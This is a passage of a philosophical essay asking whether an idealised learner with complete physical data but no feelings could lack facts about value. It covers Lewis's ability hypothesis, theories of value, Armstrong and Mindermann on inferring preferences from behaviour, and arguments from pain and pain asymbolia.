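| World | Is Ruth's brain in state B? | Would it be good for her if her present state ended? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No |

Before we know anything about Ruth, any of the four could be the actual world. If value supervenes on the physical, two possible worlds cannot agree about B and disagree about value, so at most one of worlds 1 and 2 is possible, and at most one of worlds 3 and 4. Since severe pain is bad and being free of it is not, we can cross out worlds 2 and 3. The learner's data show that Ruth's brain is in B, which rules out world 4 and leaves only world 1. The example works equally well for a valuing fact if the last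 column records whether Ruth wants her present state to end.

Feeling the pain would not rule out any more worlds. On Lewis's account of knowledge, as Schwarz explains it, an experience eliminates only the possibilities in which one is not having that experience. Ruth's pain lets her eliminate worlds 3 and 4, but the learner has already eliminated those by examining her brain. Worlds 1 and 2 contain the same brain state, so if the pain is that brain state, having it cannot help anyone tell those two worlds apart.

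Feeling the pain could help the learner if there were more to the pain than B. A dualist would add a column for how B feels, which gives eight combinations. Two worlds could then be the same with respect to B but differ in how B feels, and differ in value for that reason. The learner's data would be consistent with both worlds, and feeling the pain might rule one out. If the ability hypothesis is right, Mary's case is not a reason to add the column.

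But supervenience alone does not determine which world in each pair we should cross out. If severe pain were good for people, we would have to cross out world 1 and keep world 2, and value would still supervene on the physical. We kept world 1 because we already believed that severe pain is bad, and the learner would have to get that belief from a source other than supervenience.

### Why think that value supervenes?

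The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second action could not be right if it matched his in how much he took, how he took it, what he spent it on, how far his customers trusted him and everything that followed. We can construct similar cases about anything from genocide to insulting a neighbour's hat, and a general principle explains them better than a long list of separate connections. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that we cannot accept arbitrary variation in matters of right and wrong, though we have to accept it among physical facts.

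The master argument needs a fairly strong version of the principle. Weak supervenience requires only that things within a single world be alike in value if they are alike in other respects. It allows right actions to be those that maximize happiness in one possible world and those that satisfy Kant's categorical imperative in another. If value supervened only weakly, the learner could conclude that Ruth's pain was exactly as bad as that of a perfect duplicate in the next bed, but not that either pain was bad, because worlds 1 and 2 would both remain possible. Strong supervenience applies across possible worlds, so it rules out either world 1 or world 2. Sidgwick's point supports the strong version, since it would be just as arbitrary for the basic principles of ethics to vary from world to world.

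Premise 4 also needs the physical facts to determine people's experiences, which is the more disputed part. Jackson and Pettit (2023) observe in *Moral Functionalism* that hardly anyone denies that the ethical supervenes on the non-ethical, but many philosophers deny that the mental supervenes on the physical. If goodness is just pleasantness and pleasantness is a basic feature of the world, as some philosophers believe, then two worlds could have the same physics but different amounts of goodness. The ability hypothesis helps resist this view by answering the argument from Mary, but dualists have other arguments.

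Lewis defends a general supervenience thesis in *Reduction of Mind*. He compares the world to a picture made of a million pixels, each either light or dark. None of the picture's features could change without a change in the pixels. Lewis thought that all truths about the world depend in the same way on a pattern of fundamental properties, and that the fundamental properties in our world are physical. On this view, the physical facts also determine any truths about value.

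Lewis had to add a qualification, and Stoljar illustrates why with a world that is physically just like ours but also contains ectoplasm, a non-physical stuff that doesn't affect anything physical. Materialists should admit that such a world is possible. If the ectoplasm could suffer, that world would contain something bad that ours lacks, though the two would not differ physically. The learner therefore needs to know that nothing exists beyond its physical inventory. Lewis counted this as physical information, since whether anything else exists is a question for physics. It is hard to see what measurement could establish it, for the learner or for human beings.

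### From having the facts to working them out

There seems to be no contradiction in describing someone whose brain is in B and for whom an end to it would not be good. World 2 may be impossible, but we can't tell this just from what the words mean. We can tell from their meaning that no world contains two exactly similar people in exactly similar situations, only one of whom would benefit from relief. The philosopher Simon Blackburn called this a "ban on mixed worlds" and used it against realists, who think that words like "wrong" name properties. If no natural description of an action entails that it is wrong, he asked, why can't we combine natural descriptions with wrongness as we please? Some realists reply that we may be able to tell from our concepts that badness depends on natural features without being able to tell which ones.

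The learner might likewise know that Ruth's brain state settled whether relief was good for her, without being able to say which way.

Lewis had a short answer to the general worry about facts that follow necessarily from physics but can't be deduced from it by reasoning alone. He said that nobody could discover just by thinking that boiling is a certain molecular process, but it would be absurd to conclude that boiling isn't physical. His longer answer, drawing on Jackson, tries to show how such facts can be deduced. Suppose P is a complete physical description of a kettle. P guarantees that the water is boiling, but someone who knows P may be unable to tell, because what "boiling" refers to depends on which process plays a certain role. A second truth, Q, holds in exactly those worlds where the sentence "the water is boiling" expresses the same proposition as it does in ours. The physical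 facts settle Q too, because they settle how people use the word and which process plays the role. From P and Q together, one can deduce that the water is boiling.

If the same method works for "bad", the learner can rule out world 2, because it has complete data on how people use the word and on whatever the word refers to. So the size of the gap depends on what words like "good" and "bad" mean, which is a main point of disagreement among theories of value.

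### What the learner has on four theories of value

The table assumes that the mental supervenes on the physical.

| Theory | Do the physical facts settle what is good or bad? | Can the learner deduce the answer? | What "lacks no evaluative fact" amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral functionalism | Yes | Yes | It can state every evaluative fact |
| Evaluative facts are natural facts known only empirically | Yes | If it can find out what the evaluative words refer to | It has every evaluative fact, but may not recognize them as evaluative |
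| Non-naturalism | Yes, on most versions | No | It has no possibility left to rule out |
| Expressivism and error theory | There are no such facts | There is nothing to deduce | It lacks nothing because there is nothing to lack |

Moral functionalism, which Jackson developed with Philip Pettit, suits the master argument best. On this view, moral words get their meaning from their places in what Jackson and Pettit call folk morality, a theory we all roughly know. Some clauses of folk morality go from non-moral descriptions to moral ones, for example that inflicting suffering is bad. Others connect moral notions with each other, for example that one ought to do whatever is best. Others connect moral beliefs with behaviour, for example that people who come to believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

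Suppose we write the whole theory as one long sentence T(M₁, …, Mₙ), where the Ms are the moral terms, and replace each moral term with a variable. If "right" was the *i*th term, then:

y is right if and only if (∃x₁) … (∃xₙ) [y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

In other words, to be right is to have the property that plays the role of rightness in folk morality. The definition contains no moral terms, so someone with enough non-moral information could use it to work out which things are right. The learner could reconstruct folk morality from what people say and do, find the properties that fit it, and apply the result to Ruth.

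The relevant theory is what Jackson and Pettit have in mind by "mature" folk morality, the theory people would converge on after removing inconsistencies from their present one and dropping attitudes they came to see as mistaken. To identify it, the learner would have to work out how a very long argument would end, which it can do because its data cover what people would say in situations that never arise. But Jackson and Pettit accept that the argument might end with several similar theories rather than one. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, raises the related problem that if folk morality is undemanding enough to guarantee that some set of properties satisfies it, more than one set may do so. Refusing the operation might then be right on one set and wrong on another. The learner could not say which was correct, but it would not have missed a fact, because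 there would be no fact about which was correct.

According to a second group of theories, goodness is a natural property, but we can find out which one only by investigation, as people found out that water is H₂O. These theories seem to favour a learner with complete data, since on David Copp's definition, which *Non-Naturalism* reports, natural properties are those we know about empirically. But the learner might not recognize which properties are goodness and badness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a neighbour, Mike, who is in fact Jack the Ripper. If "Jack the Ripper" works as a proper name, then "Mike is Jack the Ripper" is necessarily equivalent to "Mike is Mike", but only learning the first could save your life. Similarly, the learner might know all about a property of Ruth's brain state without realizing that it was badness. It could find out by tracing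 what people's use of "bad" responds to, if that is what determines the word's reference.

Critics of both kinds of theory imagine a planet, Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "right" to guide their lives just as we do, but whose use of the word tracks a different natural property. If the reference of "right" depends on which property its use tracks, we and they are talking about different things. But it seems to many philosophers that we and they disagree about what is right. The learner could identify the property each population's word tracked, but if the critics are correct, it could not learn from this who was right.

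Non-naturalists, following G. E. Moore, think that evaluative properties are not natural properties and that we cannot define them in other terms. Most agree, however, that evaluative properties supervene on natural ones. If so, World 2 is impossible, though reasoning from the physical data alone cannot show this. The learner then has no possibilities left to rule out, so by Lewis's standard it lacks no information about value. A non-naturalist would reply that it may still not know that Ruth's pain is bad, which is the only thing that matters here. Some non-naturalists accept only a weaker connection, a "normative" necessity comparable to the necessity of laws of nature. On their view, World 2 would be possible in the sense that matters to Lewis, premise 4 would be false, and the learner would lack a fact.

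Jackson and Pettit object that we have no reason to think anything has these extra properties, and that it is unclear how we could know which things had them. The second objection applies to people as much as to the learner. Non-naturalists usually answer that we know about value through reflection. It would take a further argument to show that this reflection requires having felt anything. The next section examines one such argument, which claims that people learn that pain is bad by feeling it.

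Expressivists think that when Ruth calls severe pain bad, she is expressing an attitude towards it rather than describing it. Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, think that she is trying to state an evaluative fact but that there are no such facts. On either view, the learner can't lack any evaluative facts, even if it has learned nothing. There are still valuing facts, because Ruth wants some things more than others, and the learner can be right or wrong about what she wants.

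Supervenience also survives in an altered form. Following the philosopher James Klagge, one can treat it as the rule that it is a mistake to judge two cases differently while believing them to be alike in every other respect. The learner could obey this rule perfectly by being indifferent to everyone's pain. On these theories, we would want to know what attitudes the learner has or could be given, and we could not find that out from a list of the facts it knows.

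### Ignorance that rules nothing out

Mathematical theorems, like all necessary truths, carry no information in Lewis's sense. Schwarz's *The Problem of Metaphysical Omniscience* attributes to Lewis the view that there is only one necessarily true proposition and that everyone trivially knows it. But Lewis spent much of his career on questions about causation, sets and the extent of possibility, whose answers are necessary if true, and he never explained what he was finding out.

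The basic principles of ethics are probably necessary truths as well. If strong supervenience holds and severe pain is bad, then it is a necessary truth that anyone in Ruth's exact condition is in a bad one. By Lewis's standard, nobody can lack this information. A utilitarian and a Kantian who agree about all the physical facts have the same information about what is right, even though at least one of them is wrong. The conclusion that the learner lacks no fact about value is therefore weaker than it sounds, because it would also hold of someone who had all the data and thought that pain was good for people.

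Schwarz considers two ways of describing what such people get wrong. They might be ignorant of contingent facts about their own words and concepts, or they might have the knowledge but not explicitly. He thinks both ideas have some promise, but neither does everything Lewis needed. In *Lewis's empiricism*, Schwarz suggests instead that we sometimes make progress by converting information we already have into a format suited to a particular task. Someone who is given the number 8,633 has, in Lewis's sense, all the information there is about its factors. But it takes work to find that it is 89 times 97, and they can't use the factors until they have done that work. Schwarz thinks of genuine ignorance as lack of information, so he would not call this person ignorant, only unable to do something.

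A complete physical description of Ruth does not directly answer the question "is this bad for her?" Since the learner can reason without limit, it can convert the information into any form that reasoning alone can reach, as in finding a number's factors or, if moral functionalism is true, applying the definition of "right". Other conversions may take more than reasoning, like making a template in Lewis's pattern-recognizing device. If judging that pain is bad requires something like a template, the learner could have all the information and still be unable to make the judgement. The ability hypothesis leaves this possibility open and even makes it more pressing, since it classes what Mary gained as something she could lack while having all the information.

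Schwarz admits that his picture of inquiry has a somewhat relativist flavour that Lewis might not have liked. The suitable format for an answer depends on the task, so there may be no format in which an answer about value suits every purpose.

### Why behaviour does not show what people want

Whether Ruth wants the operation is a fact about her psychology and involves no mysterious kind of property. Even so, a mathematical result limits what anyone can infer about such valuing facts from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much an observer could learn about a person's preferences after seeing everything the person would ever do. This is close to Christiano's easy goal inference problem.

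They represented a person by a reward function R, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns reward functions into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows the person's complete policy π, meaning what they would do in every situation, and has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. The trouble is that for any reward function whatever, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. Suppose Ruth refuses the operation. All of the following could explain this refusal, along with everything else she does:

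- She wants to avoid severe pain more than she wants a working arm, and she chooses sensibly.
- She wants a working arm more, but fear gets the better of her.
- She wants nothing at all and would have done the same things whatever she had wanted.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and nothing else.
- She wants as much pain as possible and always chooses the option that serves her wants worst.

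Most of these explanations are silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't rule them out by preferring simpler ones, as scientists usually do. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given Ruth's policy, a very short program can construct the explanation on which she wants nothing, or the one on which she wants to do whatever she does, so these are among the simplest explanations available. Reversing both the wants and the planner also takes only a short program, so any sensible account of Ruth has a perverse counterpart that is about equally simple.

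They argued less formally that the sensible account is more complicated than the silly ones because it has to include her biases in detail. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include the size of the effect for each person and product.

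An observer that acts for someone whose reward function it cannot identify may serve that person's real preferences very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann adapted an earlier theorem to show that, whatever such an observer does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as approximately rational, and that observation cannot supply them. Researchers had usually assumed that people choose their best options most of the time and make random errors, but real errors are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann welcomed a newer approach that starts from this assumption and then adjusts the model of planning to fit what people do, though it still needs an initial assumption. The theorem applies however clever the observer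 is, so even more capable systems need assumptions or other kinds of evidence to escape it.

The learner can also examine Ruth's brain, which rules out many interpretations. If her brain represents the operation, compares the expected pain with the use of her arm, and sends the result to the systems that control speech, then it is hard to maintain that she wants nothing. But this conclusion assumes that wants and planning should correspond to distinct parts of the mechanism, and nothing in the brain marks which parts are which. If the learner finds a circuit that makes Ruth more reluctant whenever she pictures the operating theatre, it still has to decide whether the circuit registers something she cares about or interferes with her pursuit of what she cares about.

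Lewis's theory of mind offers a way to make such decisions. He thought that everyone tacitly knows a theory of how mental states work, folk psychology, and that a word like "want" means whatever state typically plays a certain role in that theory. Wants and beliefs together cause actions that would satisfy the wants if the beliefs were true, so a state that always led people away from what they wanted would not be a want. On this view, the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for are part of what "want" means. A learner that has the concept can use them to interpret the brain data and rule out the perverse accounts of Ruth.

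That seems to close most of the gap, but not all of it, because Lewis also thought that a state can play a role imperfectly and that two states can share a role. So there may be no fact about whether Ruth's dread counts as one of her values or as a distortion of them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's claim that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". This description fits the borderline cases, where deciding whether Ruth is making a mistake requires a standard of good reasoning. It fits ordinary cases less well, because what Ruth wants is a fact about her and does not by itself imply anything about what she or anyone else ought to do.

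A learner that had feelings would face the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem also applies to human observers, so people who agree about what others want must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Someone who has dreaded an operation may find it obvious that Ruth's refusal comes from fear, but they are assuming that Ruth resembles them, and their own dread does not show that she does. Having felt dread does not even settle what they themselves want, since people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and some people revise their view of what was rational after hearing an argument. Feelings may supply a useful starting assumption about other people, but a learner without feelings could adopt the same assumption as an explicit rule.

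The ability hypothesis, then, removes only one reason to think that the learner is missing facts about value, the one drawn from Mary's case. The learner could still miss some if value is non-natural, if the learner can't tell which of the facts it has are evaluative, or if it has interpreted people using the wrong assumptions.

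## Whether feeling pain teaches that pain is bad

In the four-world example, we supplied the belief that severe pain is bad. Several philosophers think that people acquire this belief by being in pain, and that someone who had never felt pain could not acquire it in the same way. If the learner has no other way to acquire the belief, it can have complete data about Ruth and still not know whether relief would be good for her.

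### Pain for the first time

Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, modelled an argument about reasons on Jackson's argument about colour. Imagine someone who has never felt pain but knows all the science of it, and who then burns her hand. Kahane thinks that she gains new normative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what is good or bad or of what people have reason to do. He was arguing against internalism about practical reason, the view that people's reasons depend on what they already want or would want if they thought clearly. The argument comes roughly to this:

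1. Before the burn, she knows every non-normative fact that one can know without having felt pain, including the facts about what she and other people want.
2. When she feels the burn, she learns why pain is bad, and why she should not inflict it on others.
3. If people's reasons depended only on their wants, the burn could not have taught her this.
4. So people's reasons do not depend only on their wants.

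Internalists will resist step 3. On their view, the burn gives her a new reason because it makes her want the pain to stop, and she notices that reason. Kahane's supporters can answer that she would put it the other way round and say she wants the pain to stop because it is bad. Kahane thought the argument raised a similar difficulty for subjectivists and constructivists, who trace value to our attitudes or to the way we reason about what to do.

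The learner is in the same position as this woman before the burn, so step 2 matters most here. If she learns a fact about value from the burn, then the learner lacks that fact.

Kahane also suggested that the case might count against physicalism. Mørch sets out the argument in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*. People can know all the physical facts without having had any particular experience, but not all the normative facts, so some facts are not physical. A physicalist could reply that there are no normative facts. David Chalmers once remarked that we can deny the existence of moral facts if we have to, but not the existence of experiences, because they force themselves on us. Kahane found this odd, since the badness of pain seems to force itself on us too. A physicalist could also say, as Loar did about colour, that the woman has found a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew.

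### What Mary could know before the burn

Mørch replaces the woman with Mary, who in one version of the story has been unable to feel pain since birth and has just cured herself. Before the burn, Mary could have learned that pain is bad by asking other people. Nearly everyone would have told her so, and she had no reason to think they were all lying. People who have never had kidney stones similarly know that kidney stones are bad, although, unlike Mary before the burn, they have felt other pains they can judge by.

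This reply somewhat challenges the view that feeling pain is the way to find out that it is bad. If it is a good way, billions of people have found out, and the learner has all their reports. If it isn't, the learner misses nothing by not feeling pain.

Kahane, however, claimed that she learns *why* pain is bad. She could have learned part of this by asking too, because people would have told her that pain is bad because of how it feels. She would have understood this answer about as well as someone who is told that a film is worth seeing for the lead actor's face but has never seen the face. To understand it fully, she needed to know how pain feels. If Lewis is right that this knowledge consists of abilities, then knowing why pain is bad could consist of what she had already heard plus the ability to imagine pain, without any further fact for her to learn.

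An ability theorist can point to other changes too. Mary may be more confident that pain is bad now that she no longer has to rely on other people's reports, although someone with billions of reports should not need one more case. She also has a new aversion. Before the burn she kept her hand off hot pans to avoid injury, and now she dreads the pain as well.

Pain is an experience, so an aversion to it should be compared with an aversion to the experience of, say, tasting coriander, not to the herb itself. Someone who hates coriander doesn't usually think she has discovered something wrong with the herb, whereas Mary thinks she has discovered something wrong with pain, and one might object on these grounds that an aversion is too little. But a person who hates the taste may well think that the experience of tasting coriander is bad, at least for her. She then seems to differ from Mary mostly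 in degree, and in how many other people share her aversion.

### Why people avoid pain

Mørch thinks the burn also teaches Mary why people *in fact* try to avoid pain. This is a claim about psychology, so denying that there are facts about value does not refute it.

She argues that knowing how pain feels explains people's behaviour in a way that no physical knowledge could. We can explain a law of chemistry by the laws of physics, but we can't explain why the most basic laws of physics hold. Mary's explanation, that people avoid pain because it feels like *this*, seems to leave no further question. If Mary wonders why anything that feels like this should put people off, she only has to attend to the pain in her hand again to find the answer.

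Knowing how pain feels also lets people predict behaviour without first observing a pattern. Mørch imagines Maya, who has never felt pain and, unlike Mary, does not know that people avoid it. Maya steps on a sharp nail. It seems that she could predict from this single case that she and everyone else will try to avoid this feeling unless they have a reason to put up with it. In another version, Maya has trained herself to suppress her reflexes, and she is so interested in studying experience that she grips an electrified wire and holds on. She never sees the pain make her try to escape, but she can tell that it would have if she had been less curious.

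The regularity has to allow for other motives, since people put up with pain to clean a wound, and some accept it as a punishment they deserve. Mørch also concedes that we can imagine pain having no effects, or happening to come before attempts to prolong it. She finds it inconceivable only that pain should make people seek it out *because of* how it feels. By contrast, even if we assume that physical things such as billiard balls have causal powers, we can imagine them having the power to pass through each other. She concludes that pain has a power to make people avoid it, that this power comes from how pain feels, and that no physical description includes this power.

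In discussing the ability hypothesis, Mørch notes that Lewis had already counted prediction among the abilities. She accepts that evolution might have given people an inborn tendency to expect others to avoid pain, but she does not think this would explain Mary's sense of understanding. Infants seem to have a similar tendency to expect that objects will not act on each other at a distance, yet adults can conceive of action at a distance and, when they think about it, find no reason why it should be impossible. To account for pain, an ability theorist would need an "explanatory ability", and Mørch cannot see what that would be.

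Papineau's account of imagination suggests one possible explanation. If imagining pain re-creates a faint copy of it, the copy presumably brings a faint urge to get away. When Mary tries to imagine people seeking out pain for how it feels, this urge makes the attempt fail. When she asks why people avoid pain, she imagines it, recoils and has no wish to ask anything further. In response to a related proposal by Papineau, Mørch objects that a copy of a state could not make the state seem more explanatory than it is. But the copy only has to make the alternatives hard to imagine, and it could do that even if the link between pain and avoidance were an ordinary contingent law.

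On this account, Mary feels that she understands why people avoid pain, but she knows no more about the causes of their behaviour than she did before. Mørch thinks it implausible to dismiss a sense of understanding without an independent reason, since we rely on such feelings in many other areas. This is a fair point, but physicalists have such a reason if they can explain why Mary would have the feeling even if she had gained no understanding.

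If Mørch is right, the fact the learner lacks is about what moves people, not about what is good for them. Such a fact would still damage the master argument, because there would be more to pain than the brain state B, and the physical facts might no longer settle how bad pain is.

Mørch concedes that an ability theorist may find Kahane's argument easier to answer than hers. It is hard to say what an explanatory ability is, but there are familiar candidates for a normative one, such as the ability to express a certain attitude or prescribe certain actions. When Mary says "now I see why it's bad", she may be using such an ability. An expressivist would say this even without accepting the ability hypothesis.

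### From how pain feels to its being bad

Lee argues in *Metaethical Experientialism* that facts about how experiences feel entail facts about how good or bad they are. By this he means that an experience that feels a certain way is guaranteed to be bad, and that anyone who knows it feels that way is in a position to know that it is bad. By "bad" he means bad in itself and to some degree, so Ruth's three months of pain could be bad even if the operation is well worth having. He suggests that readers who doubt this heat a skillet for three minutes, press a hand against it and ask themselves whether anyone who knew what that was like would be in a position to know that it was bad.

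Most philosophers think that no ethical conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises. Lee thinks that pain is a counterexample, because if we know how pain feels, we can work out from this that it is bad. He does not claim that "pain is bad" is true by definition. In his view, people who deny it are saying something false but not nonsensical, and nihilists, who think that nothing is bad, can admit that there are pains. He also disagrees with naturalists who think that we establish it scientifically.

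In support, Lee describes a "hedonic invert", someone whose pains hurt as much as ours but who concludes from them that pain is good. This person seems more confused than other people with eccentric values. Lee explains this by saying that the invert has exactly the knowledge that justifies believing that pain is bad, but bases the opposite belief on it. An ability theorist could instead say that the invert's beliefs clash with his aversions, since he presumably still wants the pain to stop while calling it good. An invert who wants more pain is very hard to imagine, but Papineau's mechanism might explain that difficulty too.

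Lee does not discuss the ability hypothesis, which at first looks incompatible with his view. He defines facts as true propositions, and only propositions can entail anything. If knowing what pain is like is just an ability, like being able to ride a bicycle, it cannot entail that pain is bad.

However, Lee's reply to a worry about physicalism suggests a way to combine the two views. Suppose the fact that Ruth is in pain just is the fact that her brain is in state B. The learner knows this fact, so it seems the learner should be in a position to know that her state is bad. Lee answers that physicalists can say that seeing what follows from the fact also requires grasping what the experience is like. An ability theorist can accept this requirement and treat the grasp as an ability. The premise is then an ordinary physical fact, and drawing the conclusion from it requires the ability to imagine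 pain.

Some ordinary inferences work somewhat like this. Someone with a description of every piece in a jigsaw may have to picture two pieces to see that they fit together. But a reasoner who couldn't picture anything could still calculate from the measurements that they fit, and the learner can calculate anything. Lee would have to say that no calculation can replace the ability to imagine pain.

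That makes it less clear that Lee has found a counterexample. If two reasoners have the same premises and only one of them can draw the conclusion, the ability may have contributed something not in the premises. Imagining severe pain usually involves recoiling from it a little, and recoiling from something is close to valuing it negatively. So an ability theorist can accept that anyone who knows what extreme pain is like is in a position to judge that it is bad, but should be wary of Lee's further claim that this judgement follows from purely descriptive facts.

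Lee also considers the view that pain is bad because people dislike it. If they dislike it because it hurts, how it feels still explains why it is bad. If it hurts because they dislike it, how it feels can also explain why it is bad, since a fact that has an explanation can still explain something else. The view is a problem for Lee's only if hurting and being disliked are independent. He asks us to imagine someone who has exactly the same experience as a person being tortured but does not dislike it. He finds this hard to imagine, and thinks that even if we could imagine it, we would find it hard to believe the experience was not bad for her.

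### Whether the learner should believe what people say

On Lee's view, the learner cannot work out from Ruth's brain state alone that her pain is bad, but it can still ask people who have been in pain. It might wonder whether to believe them, since evolution would have favoured creatures that thought pain was bad whether or not they were right. Lee replies that this kind of argument undermines a belief only if we can conceive of the belief being false. He thinks people who know how pain feels cannot conceive of an experience that feels exactly like that and is not bad.

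The learner cannot use this reply, because it cannot try to conceive of such an experience and find that it can't. It can observe that people say they find such an experience inconceivable, but it can also explain why they say so by natural selection and the way brains imagine things. That explanation does not show that their testimony is unreliable. If people do know that pain is bad, the learner may come to know it by believing them, as a child does. But it would find the belief harder to defend against a sceptic than Ruth would.

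How much this matters depends on the theory of value. If moral functionalism is true, the learner can deduce that pain is bad without taking anyone's word for it. Non-naturalists have to explain how people themselves know that pain is bad, and Lee's proposal helps them little, since he thinks his view fits badly with non-naturalism.

### Pain as evidence

Atiq argues that acquaintance with pain can support the belief that pain is bad without supplying a premise. We usually think of evidence as something we know to be true. For example, if you know that Sam committed a hit-and-run, you can infer that Sam drives a car. But Atiq thinks that in reasoning about what is good, the sensation itself can be evidence, so acquaintance with it can support a belief as knowledge does.

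If pain is just a brain state, feeling it would not rule out any world that the learner's data leave open, as the four-world example showed. But evidence can also give someone a reason to believe something without ruling out any world. For example, a student who looks at a diagram may come to see that a theorem is true, though the theorem could not have been false. The learner may lack this kind of evidence that pain is bad. It would then be missing a good reason to believe that pain is bad, but not a fact, and it might have other good reasons.

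Atiq (2025), in *Knowledge by acquaintance & impartial virtue*, uses acquaintance to explain what is wrong with people who are indifferent to others' suffering. Many philosophers have thought such people must be missing something but have struggled to say what. Atiq argues that they lack acquaintance with the other person's suffering, and that anyone who had it would necessarily be motivated to relieve the suffering. Because philosophers defend knowledge by acquaintance on grounds unrelated to ethics, he hopes his argument might persuade even a moral sceptic. He cites Colin Marshall among those who had already linked acquaintance with moral virtue.

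Atiq thinks no one can be directly acquainted with someone else's suffering. If Ruth's surgeon feels distress at her pain, the distress is his own, but its unpleasantness gives him something close to acquaintance with her suffering. He could get rid of his distress by thinking about something else. Atiq thinks that if he tries to help her instead, he shows a kind of intellectual courage, like someone who resists wishful thinking. The learner cannot show this courage because it has no distress of its own. A man who has never felt pain says in *The Stuff of Superheroes* that he has a hard time showing empathy for people in pain.

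Atiq and Duncan argue in *I Feel Your Pain* that to share someone's pain, you must be in pain yourself and aware of it from the inside, the other person must be or have been in the same pain, and you must know about their pain. "The same pain" usually means pains that feel alike in some respects, but it could also mean a single pain that two people have at once, which might be possible for conjoined twins who share parts of a brain. The learner meets only the requirement of knowing about the other person's pain. Atiq and Duncan think that being aware of pain from the inside matters a good deal. They describe someone who is in pain without noticing it and finds out from a brain scan. If he told a fellow sufferer "I feel your pain", it would sound hollow. They think sharing pain gives people character-building knowledge that they cannot get in any other way.

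An ability theorist can explain more simply why acquaintance with suffering would motivate people. Atiq defines suffering as a conscious pain together with a felt aversion to it. To be acquainted with Ruth's suffering, you would therefore have to feel an aversion to her pain, and people who felt that would naturally want the pain to stop. The aversion could explain the motivation whether or not acquaintance is a kind of knowledge. Atiq can reply that the aversion is a real part of Ruth's situation, so someone who has never been aware of anything like it is out of touch with that part. But an indifferent learner could be out of touch in this sense without being mistaken or uninformed, and could describe Ruth's aversion in perfect detail.

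### Pain that does not bother people

All these arguments assume that people who feel pain will find it bad. Patients with pain asymbolia, a neurological disorder, report feeling pain that does not hurt or that they have no inclination to avoid. If feeling pain were enough to reveal that it is bad, these patients should be in a good position to notice.

In a review of Nikola Grahek's book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, Aydede says that Grahek considered asymbolia the only clear-cut case of pain without painfulness. According to Mørch, Grahek concluded that ordinary pain seems to be a single feeling but has two parts, a sensation and a feeling of unpleasantness. In asymbolia the unpleasantness is missing. A few patients have reported the opposite condition, a pure unpleasantness that they could not describe further.

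Whether asymbolia counts as pain depends on how we use the word "pain". The official scientific definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a committee of pain researchers in 1979, describes pain as an unpleasant experience, so a pain that isn't unpleasant sounds like a contradiction. Duval and Klein (2025) reply to critics who find another contradiction in the standard reading of asymbolia. These critics say that anyone who accepts this reading must hold that pain has two parts, that asymbolia involves only one of them, and that asymbolia is pain. These claims conflict if pain requires both parts, but not if people use "pain" both for the combination and for the sensation alone.

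Mørch and Lee both avoid the problem by using "pain" only for experiences that hurt. Mørch adds that nobody has found people who feel the unpleasantness without trying to avoid it. This is a reasonable defense of their arguments, but it means that the unpleasantness, not the rest of the feeling, is supposed to show people that pain is bad. Mørch and Lee then have to identify unpleasantness by how it feels. If calling a pain "unpleasant" just meant that people mind it, Mørch's claim that unpleasant pain makes people try to avoid it would be close to a truism, as she recognizes.

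Klein interprets asymbolia differently, arguing in a 2015 article that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. On his view, their indifference reflects their relation to their pain rather than the pain itself. Suppose Mary had asymbolia when she burned her hand. If Klein is right, she could learn what the pain was like, and later remember, imagine and recognize it, without it ever seeming bad to her. Knowing what pain is like would then not be enough to teach anyone that it is bad. They would also have to care about their bodies, which is not a matter of learning another fact about pain.

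Lee could answer that not caring probably changes how the whole experience feels, so this Mary would not have the same experience as the rest of us. Similarly, he says he can imagine the person under torture not disliking her experience only if some part of it feels different. This may be true, but if every difference in whether people mind a pain counts as a difference in how it feels, no patient could be a counterexample, and asymbolia could neither support nor refute Lee's view.

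Asymbolia also does not establish the opposite conclusion, that pain is bad only because people dislike it. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, argues that one can still think pain is bad because of how it feels while accepting that people might not have disliked it and that pain nobody dislikes is not bad in itself. One way to combine these claims is to treat dislike as necessary for the feeling to be bad, but not as what makes it bad. Similarly, a match needs oxygen to light, but we say it lit because someone struck it.

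Asymbolia also counts against the idea that Mary gains only an aversion. It usually results from brain damage, so most patients have felt ordinary pain before. A man who developed it in middle age would presumably still know that the toothache he had at twenty was bad, and would still tell a friend with toothache to take a painkiller. He has kept what he learned after losing the aversion, so he cannot have learned just the aversion. He can remember that the toothache was bad even if he can no longer imagine minding it. The learner has no such memory, but it has his testimony that the toothache was bad.

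## Judging what is valuable without being able to imagine it

Lewis thought imagination was central to value as well as to knowing what an experience is like. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), published a year after *What Experience Teaches*, he defined values as what people would care about in a certain way if they could imagine things fully enough. The learner cannot imagine human feelings at all, so if Lewis was right in both papers, it could have all the information about what is valuable and still be unable to judge value in the way he thought people should.

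### Lewis's theory of value

Lewis held that a thing of the right kind is a value if and only if, under ideal conditions, we would be disposed to value it. To apply this definition, we need to know what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

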